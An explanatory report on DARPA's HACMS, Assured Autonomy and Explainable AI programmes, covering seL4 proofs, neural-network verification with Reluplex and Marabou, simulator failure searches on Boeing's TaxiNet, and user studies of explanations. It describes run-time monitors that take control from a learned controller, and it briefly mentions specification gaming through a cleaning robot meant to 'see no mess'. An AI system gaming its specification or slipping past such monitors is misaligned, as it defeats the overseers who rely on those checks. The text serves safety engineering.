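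DARPA also hired professional hackers, called a *red team*, to break into the vehicles. The team had the source code, the design documents and six weeks for each assessment. Before the researchers changed anything, the red team took over the quadcopter in flight by sending it a command to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018) that the team broke into the Little Bird in less than an hour.

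In the first phase the team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language from Galois that prevents memory errors. Ivory's rules are in line with the ones that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses for writing safe control software in the language C. The researchers then proved three things about the quadcopter:

- It is memory safe.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
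- Any proper message that reaches it will eventually have its effect on the motors.

The red team could not hack into the quadcopter, which at that point still lacked some of the original's functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation.

The second phase dealt with a more realistic problem, since rewriting all the software on an aircraft is impractical. The researchers left the camera's software unverified, running on the ordinary Linux operating system, and gave the red team full administrator rights over it. The red team could run any code there, even while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera application but could not affect the flight.

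In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a mission in Arizona under attack from hostile camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The safety pilot on board never touched the controls, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers.

Most accounts of HACMS come from people who ran it or worked on it, so the red team's findings are the best evidence. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quoted, the red team found the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack" and identified no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed. In 2021 DARPA let hackers at the DEF CON security conference attack the quadcopter, and they failed too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

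### What seL4's developers proved

The camera attack failed because of seL4, a microkernel that NICTA had developed before HACMS began. A *microkernel* is the smallest core of an operating system. It controls which parts of memory and which devices each program may use, and which other programs it may send messages to.

The developers first wrote an abstract specification of everything the kernel may do. They then proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C do only what the specification allows, and a computer checked the proof. Engineers call this *functional correctness*. It rules out memory errors and crashes caused by programming errors, because the specification allows neither. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so users need not trust the compiler that translates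 the C.

Further security proofs show that if an engineer has set up the permissions suitably, a program can never gain more authority than those permissions grant, or read or change data without permission.

On the quadcopter, one small component checked the credentials on messages from the ground, and messages could reach the flight computer only through it. If seL4 keeps the components apart, an engineer can confirm that the flight computer receives only authorised commands by closely examining that component, without checking the thousands of lines of camera software.

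Boeing's engineers could therefore improve the old helicopter in stages. They first ran its 87,000 lines of existing mission software unchanged on top of seL4. This step alone added no security. They then split the software into isolated parts and rewrote the critical ones. Launchbury called this a "seismic retrofit", after the way builders strengthen an old house against earthquakes.

The method suits a system that can operate without its dangerous part, as the Little Bird can fly without its camera. A driverless car that steers by camera depends on what the camera's software reports, and isolating that software does not make its reports true. In its third phase, HACMS added a partial remedy, a verified *geofence* that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. The geofence is a run-time monitor, software that checks a system in operation and intervenes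 when something goes wrong. Unlike correct perception, being "inside the area" is easy to define mathematically, but the monitor still needs the aircraft's position.

### Which assumptions could fail

Prabhakar described the HACMS vehicles as "unhackable" only for specified properties. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly, that remote attackers could not tamper with it, and that they could not guess the encryption keys. An attacker who stole an authorised user's identity could still order the aircraft to crash, because the team had decided not to limit what a legitimate military user could command. The guarantee about messages applied only to those that arrived, since the team could not prevent an enemy from jamming the radio link.

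The seL4 proofs also left out *timing channels*, in which a program infers secrets from how long operations take. The Little Bird's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system because of its hardware, and most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. The argument that the kernel's properties made the whole aircraft secure remained informal.

CompCert, a verified compiler that helped persuade DARPA to fund HACMS, shows what can happen in such gaps. In 2011 researchers fed random programs to a range of compilers and found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. Six years of computer time spent testing the verified parts found no wrongly translated code. Fisher and her co-authors took the bugs as a warning about assumptions, but the results are also fairly good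 evidence that proofs work for the parts they cover.

### Finding the bugs in everything else

Most software had no proof of correctness and would not get one soon. According to Prabhakar, people typically took months or years to find and fix a flaw, mostly by hand, and attackers took advantage of the delay. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest for programs that would find flaws, write repairs and install them without human help. Seven teams competed in the final on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, alongside DEF CON. Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, won. Such a program can protect far more software than a team of people writing proofs can, but an unknown number of flaws may remain when it stops finding them.

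The Air Force Research Laboratory co-sponsored the seL4 work in HACMS. It was also working with the Department of Homeland Security to test products of CRASH, an earlier DARPA programme to design computers that resist attack. A navy research centre was adopting some CRASH software to protect ships' control systems.

According to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, HACMS led Congress to direct the Pentagon to study the kind of methods the programme used. DARPA (2025) reported that parts of the government and of the defence and commercial industries now use the tools.

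### The price of a proof

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. The developers spent another nine on tools and reusable mathematics, according to Fisher and colleagues. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, thought it could repeat the whole job in less than ten person-years.

That is less expensive than it sounds. A blog post from the group, *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), put the cost at under $400 per line of code, excluding one-off investments. A comparable kernel without a proof had cost a third to a half as much. The industry's rule of thumb for conventional high-security certification, which gives less assurance, was $1,000 per line. But few people could do the work. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000.

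Verification also takes much more work as systems become more complex. Gernot Heiser, who led the seL4 work on operating systems, explained in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the length of the specification, so a specification ten times as long needs a proof about a hundred times as long. Splitting a system into independent modules helps a great deal, but almost everything in seL4 is connected to everything else. Its 8,500 lines of code needed 165,000 lines of hand-written proof.

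Computers were already doing some of this work. The best program of 2011 for solving a basic kind of logical problem took 40 seconds on a set of problems that took the best program of 2002 about 1,000 seconds on the same machine. DARPA was also combining formal methods with machine learning. By April 2016, its MUSE programme, which learned from more than 20 terabytes of open-source software, had automatically produced a provably correct version of a standard encryption method.

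In April 2025 Heiser still did not expect anyone to verify a system like seL4 at much lower cost soon, and gave automatic provers "a snowball's chance in hell" of managing it. He was comparing proofs that people write with proofs that solvers find by logical search, and did not discuss AI models that write proofs. Such models could reduce the largest part of the work on seL4, the 11 person-years of proving. They suit the task well because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so failed attempts are harmless and nobody has to trust the model.

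Somebody still has to decide what to prove, just as somebody had to choose the goal for the cleaning robot that was supposed to "see no mess". Heiser gave the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in ascending order, a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on will satisfy it.

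## How did DARPA try to assure machines that learn?

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried to assure machines that learn by gathering what evidence it could before they went into use, and then having other software check them while they ran. The researchers it funded could prove facts about small neural networks, find a system's mistakes in simulation, and take control away from a network that was about to cause an accident. However, they could not prove that a network recognises what is in front of a camera.

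DARPA (2017) announced the programme on 16 August 2017, ten months after the White House published its research plan. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, argued that existing safety standards suited machines with a person in charge and assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service. Those standards also prescribe steps for developers to follow, whereas Neema wanted developers to state their safety goals and produce evidence that the system meets them.

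### Evidence that comes with conditions

In a briefing for bidders, Neema compared two cars with electronic brakes. In the first, the driver presses the pedal. The second brakes by itself to avoid collisions, using a camera, a trained network and a controller that learns how the car responds. Engineers could assure the first car but not the second, because the second has *learning-enabled components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data.

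The programme's goal was *continual assurance*. Under Neema's definition, engineers give a provisional assurance at design time that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance as the system and its surroundings change.

The braking controller with a camera shows why the assurance has to be provisional. Its proof holds as long as the network's distance estimate is never wrong by more than e metres. If engineers establish e for dry roads in daylight, the result is what Neema called *conditional evidence*. The car can rely on it only if other software detects when night falls or rain starts.

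DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

- *Design for assurance.* Researchers would build tools to verify and test learning-enabled systems before use, including simulations that provoke behaviour nobody had anticipated.
- *Assurance monitoring and control.* Run-time monitors would enforce safety limits and detect when conditions had drifted away from the training data. Researchers would also look for ways to keep a system safe while it learns.
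- *Dynamic assurance.* Engineers normally finish an assurance case before a system enters service. Here a computer would re-evaluate the argument during operation, as the monitors reported which conditions still held.
- *Integration and experimentation.* Organisations with suitable vehicles would supply test problems and try out the tools. DARPA barred them from contracts in the other three areas, so nobody would both set the problems and solve them.

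The briefing's example was a crewless ship that had to obey the rules for avoiding collisions while trailing a vessel trying to escape. The briefing also gave targets for three phases, which DARPA planned to run over four years from 2018.

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify in advance | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
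| Computing overhead of monitoring | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in a dynamic assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth of that | A hundredth | A thousandth |

A dimension is one of the quantities that describe the system's state. In the braking example, the three dimensions are the gap and the two speeds. Neema labelled the figures as illustrations and asked bidders to propose their own measures.

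The goal in the last row is very ambitious. A thousandth of 100,000 trials is 100, and by RAND's formula, 100 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Confidence in a lower rate would have to come from proofs and simulation.

### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Verifying a network usually means checking whether its output always stays within a safe range when its inputs stay within a given range. Each neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

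The running example that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used to explain their method has one input x, two neurons a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is to carry the range through the network one step at a time.

1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
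2. The ReLUs remove the negative part, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1.
3. y is their sum, so it lies between 0 and 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The method does not rule this out because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and does not record that both depend on x. In a deep network, the bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer.

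The solution is to split the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, then b is 0 and y = x. If x is zero or less, then a is 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property. Each case is easy because linear equations replace the ReLU.

But each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

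Many neurons need no splitting, though. If x runs only from 0.2 to 1, then −x is always negative and b is always 0, so simple bounds give the exact answer. This is why a network is much easier to verify over a small range of inputs than over a large one.

One team in the programme, made up of Galois and four universities, wanted to use bounds during training as well. According to Galois' *Assured Learning*, the team planned to train networks with abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes the interval arithmetic above, so that the finished networks would be provably correct.

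### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex is an exact solver, so given enough time it either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. It puts off splitting for as long as possible by treating each neuron's input and output as separate variables whose values may be temporarily inconsistent.

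Suppose Reluplex is checking whether y can reach 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0. Since y is too small, it sets y to 0.5, which requires the output of neuron a to be 0.5 as well. But a's input is still 0, and a ReLU with input 0 must output 0, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. This forces x to be 0.5 and the input of neuron b to be −0.5, so b's output correctly stays at 0. All the constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any cases. In the main experiments, it split a neuron only after repairing it five times.

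To prove that a property always holds, the engineer uses Reluplex to search for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property is true.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft electronics. Engineers had trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together these took up less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

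Earlier tools for this job had handled only 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours of computing and more than 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also found an error in one network, whose advice for at least one input was inconsistent with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

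Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its proofs were not completely reliable. It also checked only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft following it would avoid a collision.

Reluplex came out six months before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, and Intel partly funded it, so DARPA should not get the credit for it. DARPA has a better claim to credit for its successor, Marabou. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex from scratch and has changed fundamentally since. Stanford University's *Marabou*, a page on the programme's own website, lists DARPA as one of eleven funders, along with the Federal Aviation Administration, NSF, Ford and Siemens.

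Researchers later used Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reported that the aircraft always turned away from another that was dangerously close and flying in the same direction. But it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, an unintended behaviour.

### How large a network can anyone verify?

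The difficulty of a proof depends so much on what is being proved that no single number of neurons marks the limit. For one ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took six seconds to show that very small changes to a particular input would not alter the network's advice. Proving the same for changes ten times larger took four hours.

By 2024 researchers could at least try the tools on much larger networks. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists Marabou's entries, which included classifiers of small photographs as well as the ACAS Xu networks. For photographs, verifiers generally check only that slight changes to one picture leave the classifier's answer the same.

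Two years later, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) was still extending Reluplex to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Roughly, engineers in 2025 and 2026 could prove broad properties of networks with hundreds of neurons and a few numerical inputs, but only narrow properties of larger image networks. They could not prove that a driverless car's vision system would find every pedestrian.

### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

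Boeing gave the programme a good example of a network that was too hard to verify. The network was part of TaxiNet, an experimental system for steering an aircraft along a runway. It used pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane was from the centreline and at what angle. A conventional, hand-written controller then steered the plane. Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

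The University of California, Berkeley, used its VerifAI toolkit to look for ways to break the requirement. *VERIFAI* credits Assured Autonomy with part of the funding, along with NSF, another DARPA programme and industrial partners. The toolkit builds on the search procedure that Dreossi and colleagues had published in 2017, before the programme's research began. It works as follows:

1. An engineer describes the possible scenes in terms of a few meaningful quantities. For TaxiNet these were the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the plane's starting position and angle.
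2. VerifAI picks a value for each. A flight simulator draws what the camera would see, and TaxiNet steers the simulated plane for 30 seconds.
3. A monitor gives the run a score. For the 1.5-metre rule the score is 1.5 minus the plane's greatest distance from the centreline in metres, so a negative score is a failure and a score just above zero is a near miss.
4. VerifAI records the result and can use the scores to choose scenes that are more likely to cause failures.

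VerifAI has the advantage of searching only six quantities, rather than every possible arrangement of pixels. In an earlier test on a simulated car, it found that a network failed to detect orange traffic cones when the car behind them was also orange. The car under test changed lanes too late and crashed.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran TaxiNet through more than 4,000 random scenes. The plane started up to eight metres off the centreline and had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it, after which it had to stay there. It managed this in only 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

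Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers which pictures it had used to train TaxiNet, so they had to infer the gaps in the training data from the network's failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and the plane veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. The strangest failures came on clear afternoons, when the plane's own shadow moved across the picture. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared.

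The researchers then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle and repeated the failed runs. Every run succeeded, which showed that the network was at fault, not the steering. Retraining the network on the same number of simulated pictures, but with better coverage, helped a lot.

| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
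| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the crossing but worse on most of the rest of the runway. When the researchers instead gave the network trained on random scenes further training with extra pictures of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. So an engineer who finds a failure may not be able to fix it without causing others.

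Fremont and colleagues considered a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. The percentages depend on the scenes the researchers chose, many of which began with the plane well off course, so they are useful for comparing versions but do not estimate how often the plane would fail in service.

### Handing over to something simpler

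An unreliable network can still be part of a safe system if something reliable stops it in time. Engineers call the usual design the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified one that takes over when safety is threatened. Engineers don't have to verify the high-performance controller, but the monitor that decides when to switch must be correct.

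*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics company, applied this to Boeing's taxiing system. The network steers as long as nothing goes wrong. Meanwhile, three conventional programs estimate the plane's position without using the network. One uses GPS, another finds the painted centreline with ordinary image processing, and the third uses measurements of acceleration. A selector chooses the estimate with the least uncertainty. It normally uses GPS, switches to the centreline if GPS fails or becomes less accurate, and uses acceleration when neither is available.

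A *contingency manager* then predicts where the plane would stop and commands it to continue, slow down or halt. The prediction matters because once the plane reaches the edge of the runway, it is too late to keep it on the runway.

A simplified calculation shows when it has to act. Let w be the distance from the centreline to the last safe position, y the plane's present distance from the centreline, and e the largest possible error in that measurement. The plane is moving at speed v and drifting outwards at an angle θ. If it takes t seconds to react, then brakes at rate b in a straight line, it will move sideways by another (vt + v²/(2b)) sin θ before it stops. The network may stay in charge only while

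y + e + (vt + v²/(2b)) sin θ < w.

Suppose w is 8 metres, e is 1 metre, θ is 5 degrees, t is half a second and b is 2 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the monitor must halt the plane once it is 4.4 metres from the centreline, but at half that speed it can wait until 6.2 metres. Collins included slowing down as the middle option because it gives the network more time to recover and avoids blocking the runway with unnecessary stops.

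Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. To test the whole system, its engineers deliberately trained a network poorly, using only morning pictures, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the plane safe. They did so again when a network trained only on afternoon pictures steered the plane at noon. These individual demonstrations don't establish a failure rate, but they were the right kind of test because the monitors are meant to keep the plane safe when the network fails.

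Monitoring also takes computing time. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) added a failure detector and a slow-down rule to TaxiNet. The system could then run 25 times a second instead of 33, so each cycle took about a third longer. This suggests that DARPA's 10% goal was demanding, although its targets used a slightly different measure.

### Assurance cases that change during operation

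The assurance case can also use the results of monitoring. Suppose the claim that a plane will stay on the runway rests partly on evidence that its network estimates position accurately in conditions like those in the training pictures. If a monitor detects unfamiliar conditions, that evidence no longer supports the claim. The computer can then lower its confidence in the claim and switch to another source of information or stop the plane.

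This requires a numerical measure of confidence. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, calculated one for a taxiing network with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives each estimate an uncertainty, which typically grows in conditions unlike those in the data. A wrong confidence figure could keep a bad network in control. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which describes similar measures on an aircraft, noted that the measures themselves still needed assurance.

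### Trials on land, in the air and under water

By January 2020 the first phase had ended, and researchers had tried their tools on three vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described the results.

Boeing used a simulator and a small test aircraft. During live taxiing, the assurance software detected an obstacle and steered around it. It also detected when someone obscured the camera or added noise to its images, and it stopped the plane until it was safe to continue.

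HRL Laboratories worked with the Army on an off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. A learned program sorted the points measured by a laser scanner into ground and everything else, so that the vehicle could drive around obstacles. HRL proved that its method had certain mathematical properties, and DARPA reported that the method performed significantly better than the comparison system. The third vehicle was a Northrop Grumman submersible that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania helped it do in one mission what would normally have taken several.

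DARPA did not report how many runs or failures any of these trials had, so the trials show that the tools could work on real vehicles but not how reliably. Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the tools.

The second phase moved on to avoiding collisions in flight, which is harder because a plane in the air cannot stop. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) described a network from Boeing that plans a route around another aircraft. They trained it in a simplified simulation for the equivalent of three years of flying. In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. When it failed, the planes had generally started too close together.

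Boeing demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan in Washington state in 2021. The design assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and only one other plane, which never changed course. Even so, Osipychev and colleagues thought it failed too often to work without a safety layer, which Collins supplied for the flight demonstrations. A conventional planner worked out an alternative route, and Collins' software predicted where both aircraft would go under each plan and chose one of the plans.

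No final evaluation against the 2017 targets appears to be public. DARPA's own summary, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists a toolbox, publications, workshops and a competition for verifying networks. These outputs do not show whether the programme cut physical trials to a thousandth or verified a system with six learned components.

### Did any of this show that the network saw correctly?

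The main objection to the programme is that its proofs covered small networks and narrow specifications but did little to address perception, which is why most engineers want a neural network. Cofer largely agreed by 2023. He thought engineers could soon justify using a network in the most safety-critical aircraft functions if its inputs were a few well-defined measurements. He excluded images because vision networks were huge and nobody could state their requirements properly.

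The programme's researchers had the reasonable reply that a system can be safe even if its perception is sometimes wrong. VerifAI tests whether the plane stays near the centreline, and Collins' monitors stop the plane if it strays, and neither requires a definition of what a runway looks like. HRL's work also suggests that some kinds of perception are easier to specify than others, since one can describe the ground geometrically.

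The reply works well for taxiing because GPS provides an independent check on the camera. It is less convincing for a car in a city. GPS cannot detect whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, and if engineers had a simple, proven program that could, they would need the network much less. Cofer also raised this problem in slides from 2020, asking whether engineers could really build monitors and backups that were easier to verify than the network.

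A cruder monitor may still be good enough. For example, a car could brake for any solid object its laser scanner finds in its path, however the network classifies it. That would prevent some of the worst accidents, but the car would not predict a child running out from behind a parked van.

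## What did DARPA's Explainable AI programme try, and what did it find?

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, known as XAI, tried to build machine-learning systems whose explanations would help users know when to rely on them. Its teams tested these systems on about 12,700 people. Accurate explanations often helped, especially when the system was wrong. But some popular kinds of explanation made no measurable difference, and inaccurate ones could be worse than none.

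DARPA conceived the programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. It published the solicitation on 10 August 2016, two months before the White House research plan listed explanation as a priority, so on this topic the plan endorsed work that DARPA had already decided to fund.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), called for AI systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation does harm if it makes people trust a bad system more. David Gunning managed the programme in the office run by Launchbury, who had ranked explaining as harder for AI than describing or predicting. The intended users were people who depend on a system but did not build it, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's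 alerts to pursue.

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. In the first, several teams would each build a complete system, with a more explainable model and an interface to present the explanations. In the second, psychologists would summarise what was known about how people understand explanations, then build a computer model to predict which explanations would work. In 2019, Gunning and Aha reported in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that eleven teams were building systems and that the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led a twelfth, which worked on the psychology. By then the schedule mentioned a theoretical model of explanation instead of a computer model.

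The programme had two challenge problems. One was to classify events in a mixture of video, images and other data. The other was to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, for a simulated autonomous system such as a drone. In the 18-month first phase, teams chose their own test problems. For the 30-month second phase, DARPA planned common problems and an independent government evaluator, and the Naval Research Laboratory took that role. However, the teams' published studies used many different tasks, so readers cannot rank the methods by comparing the results.

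Gunning and Aha thought that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. The evaluators wanted to know whether users liked the explanations, did their task better and trusted the system when they should. They also wanted to measure each user's *mental model*, or idea of how the system works. One way to test this is to ask the user what the system will do next. They planned to compare people who saw full explanations with people who saw partial ones or none, and with people using a conventional system.

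### Deep explanation: one network for each kind of reward

DARPA suggested three strategies. One of them, *deep explanation*, means changing a deep network or its training so that people can interpret more of what happens inside it. For example, a team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system could then report that it had classified an object as a bicycle because the object had both.

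Oregon State University applied the idea to reinforcement learning. A typical program of this kind, called an agent, estimates a number Q(s, a) for each action a it could take in situation s. Q is the total future reward it expects, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q. The number reveals which action the agent prefers but not why. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, therefore split the reward in a simple war game into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, and trained a separate network to predict each:

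Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a).

In an invented example, the agent expects attacking a large fort to earn 120 points for damage to the enemy and lose 70 for damage to friends. It expects attacking a small fort to earn 60 and lose 20. The totals are 50 and 40, so the agent attacks the large fort. A bar chart of these points shows the user that the agent is accepting more damage to its friends in order to do more damage to the enemy.

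The bars add up to the number the agent uses to choose, so they account exactly for its choice, but they do not show why each network made its prediction. For that, the researchers added *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the output. To make these maps, they changed one property of an object at a time, such as by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much each prediction changed.

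Anderson and colleagues showed 14 of the agent's decisions to 124 people with no training in AI, then asked them to describe how the agent worked. Only the group that saw both bars and maps gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent, which expected large penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

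Predicting the agent's next move was harder. Success varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved during the session.

### Interpretable models: reasoning over what a network reports

*Interpretable models* are built with a structure that a person can follow, such as a decision tree. The University of Texas at Dallas built one to answer questions about cooking videos, such as whether a certain activity takes place. A neural network first labels what is in the video, and a probabilistic model then infers how the labels relate to each other.

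As a simplified example, suppose the network gives a 60% probability that an object is an orange and 40% that it is a carrot, and a 100% probability that someone is grating it. Suppose also that when people in the training videos grate one of the two, it is a carrot nine times out of ten. The model multiplies these figures to get 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the carrot and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the orange. The probability of a carrot is therefore 0.36/0.42, or about 86%.

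A user can check each step of this calculation and see which part of the video it relied on. But the explanation starts from the network's labels, so it cannot show why the network labelled the object an orange.

### Model induction: a simple model around one prediction

*Model induction* treats the original model as a black box. The explainer changes the inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model to the results. DARPA's example was LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published earlier in 2016.

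Suppose a classifier gives a 90% probability that a photograph shows a wolf, and a user wants to know why. LIME divides the photograph into patches, hides some of them and runs the classifier again. It gives more weight to altered pictures that are closer to the original. With only two patches, the snow and the animal, the results might look like this:

| Picture | Snow visible (s) | Animal visible (a) | Probability of "wolf" | Weight |
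|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Animal hidden | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Snow hidden | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both hidden | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

LIME then looks for a formula g = β₀ + β₁s + β₂a that comes as close as possible to the classifier's answers. More exactly, it minimises the sum of w(f − g)² over the pictures, where f is the classifier's answer and w is the weight. Here the best fit is about

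g = 0.16 + 0.67s + 0.07a.

The snow contributes roughly ten times as much as the animal. A user who learns this should not trust the classifier to identify a husky in snow or a wolf on grass.

LIME works on almost any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. But the formula describes the classifier only near this photograph, so another photograph needs a new fit. Hiding patches also produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's outputs for them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

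Charles River Analytics, whose team included two universities, wanted to explain AI systems' outputs in terms of causes. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system that misses a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothes, but the system's inputs are pixels. The team therefore learned a separate causal model that connected things people can name, such as height or clothing colour, to the system's output.

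Even with an accurate causal model, it is hard to choose which cause to give as the explanation, because many different changes would have altered the result. Druce and colleagues used an example from philosophy in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people blame only the gardener. No one knew how to program that judgement in general.

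### An agent with nothing to explain

The Charles River team first tried its method on an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent regularly finished most of the first level. It sometimes headed towards an enemy and turned away at the last moment, which looked clever. The researchers hoped for explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", which implies that the agent would have kept going if the enemy had not been there.

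Druce and colleagues could not get any sensible explanations. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent instead of their method. They removed enemies, moved the player and marked parts of the board as already visited. Every change made the score fall sharply, even those that should not have made the game harder. The agent had memorised good moves for situations it commonly met, without learning any general rule about enemies. They compared it to an actor who storms out of the room because the script says so, and who doesn't know what to do in a scene that isn't in the script.

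This was arguably one of the programme's most useful results. The agent's score had not revealed the problem, just as a low error rate can hide failures on slightly altered photographs. Asking what the agent would have done otherwise exposed the problem. The remedy was more varied training rather than a better explanation. In another game, after training on 10,000 variations, one algorithm handled 90% of new levels and another handled 80%.

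### Did explanations help people work with an AI?

For its main user study, Charles River used StarCraft II, a game about commanding armies. Participants defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks. One of their rules made it fail if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd.

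After seeing explanations, participants scored better and made better choices about when to use the helper. Some worked around its flaws, for instance by luring enemies out of the bottom left. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. The test was favourable, however, because the researchers had planted failures that followed neat rules, unlike the Amidar agent's failures.

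People also brought their own firm ideas about the helper. They described it as scared of big enemies, or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was just attacking whatever was nearest. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

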